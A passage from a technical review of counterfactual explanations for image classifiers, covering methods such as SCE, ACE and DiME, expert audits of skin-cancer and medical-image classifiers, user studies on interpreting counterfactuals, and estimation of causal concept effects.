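| FastDiME, a faster variant | 57.5% | 8.5% | 24.0% | 8.8% | 77.5% | 46.5% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 94.0% | 100% | 96.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% |

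On the photographs with tags, DiME's flip rate was close to SCE's, but only about one in eight of DiME's flips worked on the copy. On ordinary smile photographs, however, ACE had more confirmed flips than SCE (97% against 75%).

Because the factors in Square are known exactly, we can also check whether the edits changed the right one. The classifier mostly relied on the background. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues divided the rate at which the edits changed the background by the rate at which the background determined the classifier's answers, so a faithful method should score about 1. SCE scored 1.04, ACE 0.37, FastDiME 0.07 and DiME 0. Smoothing was essential to SCE, which flipped only 2% of the images without it. Without the diffusion model, SCE flipped 48.5%, but fewer than half of those flips worked on the copy.

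They also tested whether the counterfactuals could help repair the classifier. A simulated user, who knew the true factors, looked for edits that had flipped the answer by changing only the shortcut. These pictures went back into the training data with their original labels, and the classifier trained again. The gain is the share of its errors that disappeared, measured on test images without the planted correlation:

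$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{1-\text{accuracy before}}$$

SCE's gain was 93.4% on Square, compared with 9.3% for the best of the other methods. It was 69.6% compared with 37.8% on the photographs with tags, and 22.0% compared with 16.3% on tissue.

The follow-up by Bender, Kunz and colleagues, which repeated the Square test with four training runs, makes these results look less decisive. SCE's gain was similar, at 90.6%, but DiME gained 69.1% with confirmed flips on only 8% of images. A few good examples may be enough to repair a simple classifier, so a large gain doesn't show that most of the counterfactuals are good.

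Some adversarial patterns also fool the copy meant to expose them, because they work on every classifier trained on the same data. For a classifier of blond hair, SCE produced confirmed flips on 96.5% of photographs, but randomly chosen examples often had masks and textures painted over the faces. In a similar edit, a black outline around the face removed the "smiling" label without changing the smile. The 2025 paper had treated this outline as a strategy of the classifier that SCE had revealed.

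DiDAE, the fast method that changes one component at a time, produced confirmed flips on only 58.9% of the same photographs, but its gain was 35.5%, compared with 23.4% for a single run of SCE. Many of its unsuccessful edits changed the intended feature but didn't flip the classifier's answer, because the classifier used both hair colour and sex, and the feature left unedited still favoured the original answer.

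### Errors from the generator

Qiao and colleagues noticed that when ACE made young women look old, it sometimes left dark patches on their chins. They attribute the patches to the correlation between beards and age among the men in the photographs. But the pictures don't show whether the generator or the classifier picked up that correlation. The patches are a finding about the classifier if it treats beards as a sign of age, but an error if the generator adds them whenever it makes a face older. Darkening only the chin in a set of photographs and running the classifier on them would help to show which explanation is right.

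Qiao and colleagues' own method, CECAS, penalizes changes to features that a helper model has identified as spurious. The edited images look cleaner, but the flip rate and COUT fall as the penalty grows. They infer that many of the earlier flips had relied on shortcuts. Someone auditing a classifier has a reason not to use the penalty, because it hides the shortcuts they are looking for.

A generator may also be unable to produce the feature the classifier responds to, like the ordinary GAN that could produce only healthy retinas. In that case, a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the classifier ignores the feature.

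Bender, Kunz and colleagues measured how much goes wrong between requesting an edit and drawing it. They trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats on photographs filtered so that a jet of water revealed the class. A simple linear approximation of the classifier predicted that 444 edits to the water-jet component would flip its answer. Once the generator had drawn the edited images, only 109 flipped the real classifier's answer, and in 92 of those a second measurement confirmed that the component had moved in the requested direction. For another component, automatically labelled "hertfordshire", the count fell from 309 predicted flips to 4. Without drawing and checking the edits, this component would have ranked second among the features the classifier uses.

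Even a confirmed edit can be hard to interpret. When the same researchers edited the "tracks" component in pictures of railway cars, the generator often rearranged the whole scene and sometimes removed the car. Tests with classifiers known to use or ignore a concept can expose some of these errors. With text, comparing two rewrites can cancel some side effects.

### Working without a generator

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* avoids these errors by not using a generator. To explain why a classifier found no disease in a scan, it uses pixel values from scans in which the classifier did find disease.

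To prepare, the method uses a tool called ReX, which covers parts of each diseased scan to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to classify the scan as "tumour". A stricter version also requires that covering those pixels changes the classification. For a new scan classified as healthy, the method finds the most similar diseased scan and takes the pixel values ReX identified there. It marks a small rectangle on the new scan, by default at the corresponding location, and changes the pixel values inside it step by step towards those values, running the classifier after each step. If the classification never changes, it tries a larger rectangle.

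The researchers tested 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. With the stricter sets of pixels, the method changed the classifier's answer for 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67% of the skin photographs within 0.48. It beat a GAN and a diffusion model at short distances. On the skin photographs, both generators succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed, but they sometimes replaced most of the picture.

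The GAN's counterfactuals also resembled each other much more than the original images did. The researchers take this as evidence that the GAN had learned one transformation and applied it to every image, although they note that a shortcut in the classifier may have contributed.

The comparison somewhat favours their method, because the test scores small changes higher and the method searches for them. The edits also don't have to look like disease. The researchers consider this acceptable for an audit, where a harmless change that makes the model answer "tumour" exposes a fault. But Browne and Swift's objection applies if the altered rectangle means nothing to a radiologist, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether clinicians find the pictures useful. The method also needs a varied collection of diseased scans.

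### What "minimal" can mean

People often describe a counterfactual as the minimal change that flips the output. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) survey how hard it is to find that change and prove some new results. An efficient algorithm exists for a single decision tree. For a common type of neural network with yes-or-no inputs, even deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

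One might hope to find a change that is nearly minimal. Write $C(\delta)$ for the quantity that Wachter and colleagues minimize, the penalty for missing the desired output plus the weighted size of the edit $\delta$. Let $\delta^*$ be the best possible edit and $n$ the number of units in the network. Artelt and colleagues prove that for any polynomial $p(n)$, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an edit $\delta'$ with

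$$C(\delta')\le 2^{p(n)}\,C(\delta^*)$$

unless P = NP. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer. With $p(n)=n$ and 20 units, the factor is already about a million. The proof encodes a hard logic puzzle, called 3-SAT, in the network, so that an algorithm with such a guarantee could solve the puzzle.

With 50 yes-or-no inputs, an edit changes between 1 and 50 of them, so a counterfactual can be at most 50 times larger than necessary, not a million. The factor of a million arises because an efficient algorithm may find no edit that produces the desired output even though one exists, so a failed search is weak evidence that there is no counterfactual.

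The theorem concerns the worst case, and ordinary trained networks may be much easier. It also doesn't cover continuous inputs, which Artelt and colleagues describe as largely unexplored. They suggest looking for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the "best" one. In most papers, "minimal" is best read as the smallest change that the search found, by the chosen measure of distance. The claim that no smaller change would work is justified when researchers can try every input, as Mayne and colleagues did, or when the type of model allows an exact solution.

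### A checklist

| What one sees | What may have gone wrong | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer flips, but the pictures look the same | The edit is adversarial | Run the edited picture through a separately trained copy |
| The copy flips too, but the pictures contain smears, masks or outlines | An adversarial pattern works on both classifiers | Look at a random sample of edits, not selected ones |
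| The change is easy to name, but has no effect on other pictures | The search exploited a quirk | Make the same change to many pictures |
| Several concepts change together | The generator or the classifier has linked them | Change each one separately |
| The same extra feature appears when explaining unrelated classifiers | The generator adds it | Use a different generator |
| The search keeps failing, or its results all look alike | The generator can't draw the relevant feature | Test real pictures with and without the suspected feature |
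| Closeness and realism are excellent, but many searches failed | The scores cover only the easy cases | Compare methods on the same images and report the failures |

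## Interpreting counterfactuals by eye and by expert judgement

After an edit passes the usual checks, someone still has to say what changed and what that suggests about the model. Researchers mostly do this by looking at the pictures or reading the texts.

### From pictures to a hypothesis

Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes a face classifier label a photograph "old". They draw 100 photographs at random from those the classifier labels "young", because hand-picked ones would tend to confirm their suspicions. They generate three counterfactuals for each photograph, each from different random noise, because a single counterfactual shows only one of several ways to change the label.

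People who don't know what the researcher suspects then describe the differences in their own words. Ideally, they also don't know which picture the classifier labelled old, because anyone who knows will look for wrinkles. It helps to include pairs in which the generator redrew the photograph without trying to change the classifier's answer. If people report smoother backgrounds in those pairs too, the generator is probably responsible for the smoothing.

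One person will write "crow's feet" and another "lines by the eyes", so the researcher groups similar descriptions and counts how often each feature increased and decreased. Suppose lines around the eyes increased in 55 of the photographs and decreased in 4. Those 4 are worth examining, as are real photographs of people with deep lines whom the classifier labels young. A few exceptions don't refute the idea that the classifier uses lines to judge age, because it can use many features at once, but they may show, for example, that lines matter only in brightly lit photographs.

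The result is a hypothesis, roughly that the classifier can respond to lines around the eyes in photographs like these. It still assumes that the lines moved the output, rather than something else that changed with them. As with any other count of flips, the 55 photographs don't show how often adding lines would flip the answer or how far it would move the score.

The results also can't rule out concepts that nobody saw. Suppose the classifier responds to hearing aids as well, but they would appear in the counterfactuals for only 3% of photographs. The probability that a random sample contains no such photograph is

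$$0.97^{30}=0.40 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.97^{100}=0.05$$

for samples of 30 and 100. A larger sample reduces this risk, but it doesn't help if the generator can't draw hearing aids or the describers overlook them.

### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues followed most of these steps to study five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from similar-looking harmless growths. They describe the work in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, whose journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Two of the classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, came from smartphone apps. DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research, and SIIM-ISIC was modelled on the winner of a melanoma-detection competition.

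The researchers used ordinary clinical photographs and dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument. They trained a separate generator for each classifier and image type, ten in all. From each image, the generator produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, compared the two versions with each other instead of with the original, so that any change the generator made to every picture would tend to cancel out.

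An earlier version of the generator could also wrongly alter features that accompany melanoma even if the classifier ignored them. To show this, DeGrave and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary images, then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generators. The earlier version altered the dot, although the classifier had never seen one, while the corrected version left the dot unchanged.

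The researchers kept an image only if its counterfactuals worked for all five classifiers and neither dermatologist found visual flaws in them. Of the 889 clinical photographs in the dataset, 92 passed, and the researchers added 100 dermoscopic images. This selection made the classifiers easy to compare, but the clinical findings come from the roughly one in ten photographs that every generator could edit well.

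The 192 images gave 960 pairs. The dermatologists worked separately, without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which picture was the "malignant" one. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The team then merged similar descriptions, such as "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines", into a list of standard attributes. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from the list or type something new. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

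The score for classifier $c$, attribute $a$ and direction $d$ (more visible in the benign or the malignant picture) is

$$S_{c,a,d}=\frac{1}{|E|\,|I|}\sum_{e\in E}\sum_{i\in I}s_{e,c,a,d,i}$$

where $s$ is 1 if dermatologist $e$ noted that difference for image $i$, and 0 otherwise. $|E|$ and $|I|$ are the numbers of dermatologists and images. A score of 0.3 could mean that both dermatologists noted the attribute in 30% of pairs, or that one noted it in 60% and the other never did.

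| Difference between the pictures | Which way it pushed the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Malignant, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant | No guideline found |
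| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier | No guideline found |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier | No guideline found |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and both image types, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs.

DeGrave and colleagues also asked dermatologists which picture in each pair looked more like melanoma. They measured each dermatologist's agreement with each classifier using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was negative for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. It was highest for Scanoma, although some of the other classifiers were more accurate, so a classifier whose counterfactuals make sense to experts is not necessarily more accurate.

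The researchers later tested one attribute, pinkness, with a prescribed edit, shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their dataset and running the classifiers again. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. But how often the dermatologists noted pinkness was a poor guide to the size of its effect. They noted it most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, whereas the colour shifts changed DeepDerm's output most, lowering it by 0.17. DeGrave and colleagues warn that the two measures are not comparable, partly because people notice some changes more easily than others.

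The influence of most other attributes remained a hypothesis, because no reliable tool could, for example, add an irregular pigment network to a lesion without changing anything else. This limitation matters most for darker surrounding skin, which appeared most prominently for SIIM-ISIC, a classifier trained only on light skin. The pictures couldn't show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting. Either could lead to worse predictions for people with dark skin, but the remedies might differ.

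### A panel for eye photographs and X-rays

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used a discussion panel instead of independent annotators. They studied eight prediction tasks on chest X-rays and on photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye. Their generator, StylEx, changes one style coordinate at a time, so the panel saw each change separately.

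The researchers chose what to show by counting the images whose prediction shifted by more than 0.15 when a coordinate changed. An attribute that shifted every prediction by 0.10 would therefore not have reached the panel.

The panel had seven members, six of whom co-wrote the study, and included an ophthalmologist, a radiologist, engineers and social scientists. The medical specialist for each image type described what had changed, and the whole panel discussed why the change might help the classifier. Because the panel worked towards a consensus, there is no agreement statistic. The members also knew what each classifier was predicting.

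Some of the attributes were familiar signs of disease, which suggests that the method can find real signs. The cataract classifier responded to spoke-shaped opacities in the lens, and the classifier for abnormal X-rays responded to an enlarged left side of the heart. Others were surprising, such as thicker eyeliner, which raised the predicted probability of low levels of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood.

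To check for confounding, Lang and colleagues had also trained most of the classifiers to predict age and sex, and measured how each attribute changed those predictions. Eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using eyeliner as a sign of sex or age. The panel's social scientists helped with questions like this, which a purely medical panel might not have asked.

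The panel's hypotheses were partly about the classifier and partly about the world, and the two parts need different tests. Adding eyeliner to photographs can show whether the classifier responds to it, but finding out why eyeliner accompanies low haemoglobin requires data about patients.

Experts can also explain a result after seeing it, whatever its direction. The collarbone typically sits higher in X-rays taken at a hospital bedside. The panel expected more bedside X-rays among Black patients, so a higher collarbone should have raised the predicted probability that the patient was Black, but the probability fell. The panel then suggested that the dataset might explain this, because White patients made up a larger share of its bedside X-rays than of its standard ones. That explanation may well be right, but the evidence for it would be stronger if the panel had predicted the direction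 beforehand.

Even naming a change correctly can be difficult. The study's abstract links *under*-exposed X-rays to predictions of abnormality, while its results section links those predictions to *over*-exposed, darker X-rays. In other cases, the experts could see that a picture had changed but couldn't say how.

Lang and colleagues compared the attributes with earlier medical research and with the make-up of their datasets, and left further tests to future studies. They state that the method was not designed to establish causes. Researchers have since applied similar methods to other kinds of medical image. For example, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) use diffusion models with pathology classifiers in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*.

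### Do viewers reach the right conclusions?

Nobody knows exactly which features the medical classifiers use, so the experts' descriptions can't be checked against a known answer. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) created a task with a known answer, using generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. One pair of legs is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy, but in a narrow middle range the leg position could belong to either animal.

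In that range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a classifier could do better by using colour. The shape of the blocks tended to differ between the animals too, but only where the legs were already enough to identify the animal. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

The researchers measured what their classifier had learned by changing one attribute at a time, a prescribed edit that is easy when a program draws the pictures. They then recruited 240 people online, all with academic degrees, and showed each of them one of three displays:

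- a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's output, with no explanation
- rows of counterfactuals, each showing one animal gradually changing from one type to the other
- "concepts" found automatically inside the network, shown as highlighted regions of example pictures

After watching training videos, participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstanding, leaving 192.

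The table compares each attribute's effect on the classifier with the share of participants who judged that effect correctly. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the classifier's output that a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains. It is near zero if changing the attribute moves the output in no consistent direction.

| Attribute | Median change in log-odds | $R^2$ | Correct: sorted grid | Correct: counterfactuals | Correct: concepts |
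| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leg position | 2.49 | 0.93 | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | 0.89 | 0.75 | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 0.58 | 0.31 | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 0.52 | 0.01 | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (effect of bending) | 0.61 | 0.00 | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between the counterfactuals and the sorted grid could easily be due to chance (P = 0.44). The counterfactuals did help people notice the legs and the colour, but made them more likely to think the background mattered. These three differences were statistically significant.

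The mistakes about the background have an unusually clear explanation. The classifier was an invertible network $\varphi$, which can run backwards from its internal features to a picture. It computes its score from those features with a set of weights $w$, so the counterfactual of a picture $x$ is

$$\tilde x=\varphi^{-1}\bigl(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\bigr)$$

and the score changes by exactly $\alpha\,w^\top w$. If $w^\top w$ is 4, choosing $\alpha=0.5$ raises the log-odds by 2. No separate generator is involved, yet the background still changed slightly along with the animal. Twelve participants noticed the change and concluded that the background was relevant. They account for nearly all the wrong answers about it, since 21% of the 62 people in this group is 13.

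Sixt and colleagues measured these changes with another network, trained to predict the attributes from an image. The background changed by 0.045, compared with 0.440 for colour, 0.624 for shape and 0.662 for the legs. Shape changed more than colour in the counterfactuals, although colour had the larger effect on the classifier.

Which answers count as correct depends on what "relevant" means. Bending the animal changed the output slightly more than changing the block shape did, but in no consistent direction, and the study counts posture as irrelevant. Someone who marked posture as relevant was wrong about the general pattern but might have been right about a particular picture.

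Many participants expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture. One dismissed colour because both types included blue animals. Most people who reasoned this way missed the effect of colour, whichever display they saw. This is a good reason to count and investigate exceptions instead of immediately rejecting the hypothesis.

Other user studies have had mixed results, according to a review in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022). In one study of an app that estimates whether someone is over the drink-driving limit, counterfactuals helped people predict the app's answers in new cases. In another, on insulin advice, they did not improve predictions, and people followed the app even when it was wrong. A study with 1,150 participants had a classifier guess what people had drawn. When it guessed wrongly, examples of the intended object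 improved people's understanding, but examples from other classes didn't. The review found only a handful of user studies on images, several with too few participants, including the bird-teaching experiment by Goyal and colleagues. Only about 7% of the counterfactual methods in the literature had been specifically tested with users.

### The edits people would make themselves

Delaney and colleagues also reversed the usual experiment by asking people to make counterfactuals. They showed 42 people handwritten digits that a classifier had misread, such as a 5 it had read as a 3. Participants used a simple drawing tool to edit each digit so that the classifier would read it correctly. The researchers also told one group to make the smallest changes possible. In a pilot, five more people edited sketches of everyday objects. The researchers then ran four counterfactual methods on the same pictures.

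People made larger edits than the methods did, and the results looked more like typical members of the correct class. Someone correcting a badly written 5 tends to draw a better 5, whereas a search for a small edit may stop at an odd shape just across the classifier's boundary. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations that look like typical members of the correct class. However, participants drew their own counterfactuals rather than choosing between finished ones, so the experiment is more direct evidence of what people produce than of what they prefer.

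The human drawings also do not show what the classifier uses, because the participants knew the right answer but had no way to know why the classifier had missed it. A drawing of a clear 5 may help explain what a 5 looks like without revealing anything about the error. The odd shape may reflect the classifier more accurately, though it is harder to interpret.

In *V-CECE*, Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) measured this gap between people and classifiers on street scenes, classified by whether a car should stop or move. For each scene labelled "stop", their method finds a similar scene labelled "move" and lists the objects to add, remove or replace to get from the first to the second. An image generator then makes these edits one at a time until the classifier's prediction changes.

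Thirty-one people looked at the resulting sequences, marked the step at which they thought the answer should become "move", and said whether the picture was free of serious visual flaws.

| Classifier | Type | Edits before the classifier changed | Edits before people changed | Pictures without serious flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet | Convolutional network | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.7% |
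| ConvNeXt | Convolutional network | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34.2% |
| EfficientNet | Convolutional network | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.2% |
| Swin | Vision transformer | 6.31 | 2.25 | 56.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Vision-language model | 2.91 | 1.88 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Vision-language model | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Vision-language model | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | Vision-language model | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70.0% |

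The specialised image classifiers needed three to five more edits than people did, and the vision-language models, all since superseded, needed 0.9 to 1.6 more. In one scene, people thought the car could move as soon as the vehicle blocking the road was gone, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answer at the same step. DenseNet took six steps to change its answer, by which time the pavement and a building had also disappeared and the picture had a strange halo.

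Spanos and colleagues conclude that the vision-language models understand the scenes in terms similar to people's and that the other classifiers do not. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the design exaggerates it. Each sequence stops when the classifier changes its answer, so people can't choose a later step. If the classifier changes its answer too early, people can only say that no step was enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also chose the order of the edits in some sequences, which may have favoured the Claude models. Spanos and colleagues call the survey modest in size and plan to measure how much the raters agree.

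Visual flaws also make the later steps hard to interpret. If the early edits don't change the classifier's prediction, more edits follow, and each can damage the picture further. When DenseNet's prediction finally changes, the cause may be the missing building, the halo or the accumulated damage. The first step is easier to interpret. DenseNet still predicted "stop" after the blocking car was removed, so removing the car was not enough to change the prediction in that scene, although it may have changed the score.

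## Measuring how much one concept moves the output

To find out how far a concept moves a classifier's score, a researcher can add the concept to every image in a set, remove it from every image, and compare the average scores. Goyal, Shalit and Kim (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the result as the causal concept effect:

$$\text{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\bigr]$$

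Here $f(I)$ is the classifier's output on image $I$, $C$ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean over a population of images. $do(C=1)$ is an intervention that puts the concept into every image and changes nothing else. The causal concept effect is the average effect of this prescribed edit. Goyal's other work, on swapping regions between bird photographs, used a flip search instead. The population can be any set of images, such as only those the classifier gets wrong.

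### Why comparing groups goes wrong

Without the two $do$ terms, the formula gives the plain difference between images that happen to contain the concept and images that don't:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I)\mid C=1\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I)\mid C=0\bigr]$$

This difference can be calculated without editing any inputs, but confounding distorts it. Goyal and colleagues measured the distortion using pictures of a single red or green bar, which a classifier had to label as horizontal or vertical. They could recolour any bar exactly, so they knew the true effect of colour on the classifier's output. In one version of the data, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. The classifier ignored colour, so the true effect was 0.00, but the group difference was 0.21. With equal numbers of each orientation, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, so even a perfect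 classifier would show a difference of 0.20.

When 98% of the horizontal bars and 2% of the vertical ones were red, the classifier did use colour, with a true effect of 0.47. The group difference was 0.97, but a perfect classifier that ignored colour would have had a difference of 0.96 on the same pictures. The group difference is therefore almost useless for telling whether the classifier uses colour.

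The standard remedy in causal inference is adjustment, which compares images that share all their other concepts $K$ and then averages over those concepts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I)\mid do(C=c)\bigr]=\sum_k \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I)\mid C=c,\,K=k\bigr]\,P(K=k)$$

For the bars, this means comparing red with green among the horizontal bars, doing the same among the vertical ones, and averaging the two differences. The adjustment works only if $K$ includes every concept responsible for the confounding. Goyal and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee this for photographs, though they think partial adjustment is usually better than none. Adjustment also needs enough images of every combination, and green horizontal bars are scarce when 99% of horizontal bars are red.

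They also tested TCAV, an earlier method that Kim helped develop. TCAV finds a direction for the concept inside the network and counts the share of images for which a small step in that direction would raise the class score. It gave colour a score of 0.76 for the classifier that ignored colour. Even without confounding, TCAV measures how often the class score would rise, not by how much. When Bjøru and colleagues applied TCAV to women a classifier had labelled unattractive, arched eyebrows scored 0.995. Yet adding arched eyebrows to the young women in this group changed the label only 3.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that correlated concepts had influenced TCAV, but both figures could be right if arched eyebrows slightly raise almost everyone's class score.

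### Generating a pair or editing a real image

For most images, nobody can change a concept as cleanly as the colour of a bar. Goyal and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses an image into a latent vector $z$ and a decoder generates an image from $z$, a class label and a concept label. Because the concept label is a separate input, they can change it while keeping $z$ and the class label fixed.

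They estimate the effect in two ways. The first is to generate two images from the same random $z$, one with the concept and one without it, and subtract the classifier's outputs. The second is to encode a real image, flip its concept label, decode the result, and compare the classifier's outputs on the edited and original images. Editing is closer to an ordinary counterfactual explanation, and it also gives the effect for a particular real image, which random pairs cannot do.

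They tried both methods on the bars and on photographs of bathrooms and showers, some of which had a cut-out object, such as a dog, pasted in. The percentages are the share of images in each class that were red or contained the object.

| Data | Share in each class | True effect | Generated pairs | Edited images | Group difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
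| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| Pasted object | 95% and 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 |

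The generated pairs always gave an estimate within about 0.06 of the true effect, while the edited images usually gave about half the true effect. The group difference was always too large.

The researchers chose bathrooms and showers because classifiers confuse them. When two scenes were easy to tell apart, the classifiers learned to ignore the object, and its effect was zero. A shortcut's effect can therefore depend on how hard the task is without it, as well as on how strongly it correlates with the class.

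A gender classifier trained on CelebA photographs, selected so that 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses, gave one person with glasses a 0.88 probability of being a woman. With the glasses edited out, the probability fell to 0.40, an individual effect of 0.48. Another classifier, trained on photographs in which 60% of the women and 40% of the men wore glasses, gave a different person 0.94 with glasses and 0.92 without, an effect of 0.02. Nobody knows the true effect for either photograph, because there is no exact way to remove someone's glasses from a picture.

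### Why editing may have halved the estimate

Goyal and colleagues do not explain why the edited images did so much worse on the bars. Rare combinations cannot be the whole reason. Turning a horizontal bar green produces a combination that was very rare in the VAE's training data, but one image in each generated pair may also show a rare combination. Both methods use the same decoder, but they differ in where $z$ comes from and in whether the comparison includes a real image.

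A vector encoded from a red bar may keep traces of red, which the decoder then mixes with the instruction to draw green. Suppose the classifier assigns "horizontal" a probability of 0.95 for a red horizontal bar and would assign 0.37 for the same bar in green, so the true effect of the color change is 0.58. If the edit turns the bar brown instead of green and the probability falls only to 0.65, the estimated effect is 0.30. Random vectors may carry fewer traces of the original color, which would explain why the generated pairs did better.

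The other possibility is that the classifier responds to some effect of the redrawing itself, such as blur. If redrawing shifted every score by the same amount, that would not halve the estimate when half the bars are red. A drop of 0.1, for example, adds 0.1 to the apparent effect when the original image has the concept and subtracts 0.1 when it doesn't, so the errors cancel. They would not cancel in the version with 99% and 50%, where about three quarters of the bars are red. The estimate there was only 0.04, and redrawing may have contributed to that error.

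One can separate the two explanations by redrawing each image with its concept label unchanged. Any difference in score between the original and the redrawn image comes from the redrawing. A colour detector can then check whether the edited bars are green.

Editing sometimes worked. On coloured handwritten digits, edited images came within 0.005 of the true effect of colour, which ranged from 0.058 to 0.094. They also seemed accurate for blond hair in the gender classifier, although the reference value there came from edited photographs too, made with another generator called StarGAN. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training photographs were blond, edited images gave 0.513 and generated pairs gave 0.585, compared with a reference value of 0.523. If editing real photographs tends to understate effects, both 0.513 and 0.523 could be too low.

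### Two control tests

When the true effect is unknown, Goyal and colleagues suggest testing the generator on concepts whose effects are predictable. One test uses the class itself as the concept. If the generator turns a 3 into a 7, the output of a good digit classifier should change greatly. The other test uses a concept that should have no effect, such as a label assigned to each image by a coin toss.

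They ran both tests on the coloured digits. The classifier gives ten probabilities, one for each digit, and the score is the average absolute change in them. A complete switch from one digit to another changes two of these probabilities by 1, so the maximum score is 0.2. Changing the digit scored 0.152, and changing the coin-toss label scored 0.003.

Failing either test suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, but they could also be wrong when both tests are passed. Both tests might have missed the problem with the bars, because an edit that changes colour only halfway could still change the class well, and a label set by coin toss has no visible feature for the generator to draw. A stricter test would use a visible concept that the classifier ignores, such as colour for one of the bar classifiers. Goyal and colleagues reported the tests only for the digits, where the estimates were already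 accurate.

### Changing a concept by degrees

Many concepts are not simply present or absent. Fur can be white, grey or black, and a classifier might respond differently at each stage. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, create the stages with a diffusion model that edits photographs according to written instructions, such as "change the fur color to black". At each denoising step, the model predicts the noise once with the instruction $c$ and once without it, written $\varnothing$, and combines the predictions:

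$$\bar e=e(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\bigl[e(z_t,c)-e(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

The guidance strength $s$ controls how closely the result follows the instruction. Penzel and Denzler raised it from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which gives 92 versions of a photograph with increasingly dark fur. They ran the classifier on each version and calculated the average size of the change per step:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\bigl|\nabla_x f(I_x)\bigr|$$

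Here $I_x$ is the image at stage $x$, $n$ is the number of stages, and the gradient $\nabla_x f$ estimates how much the output changes from one stage to the next. A score of 0.01 means an average change of one percentage point per step. With only two stages, the score is the absolute value of the individual effect.

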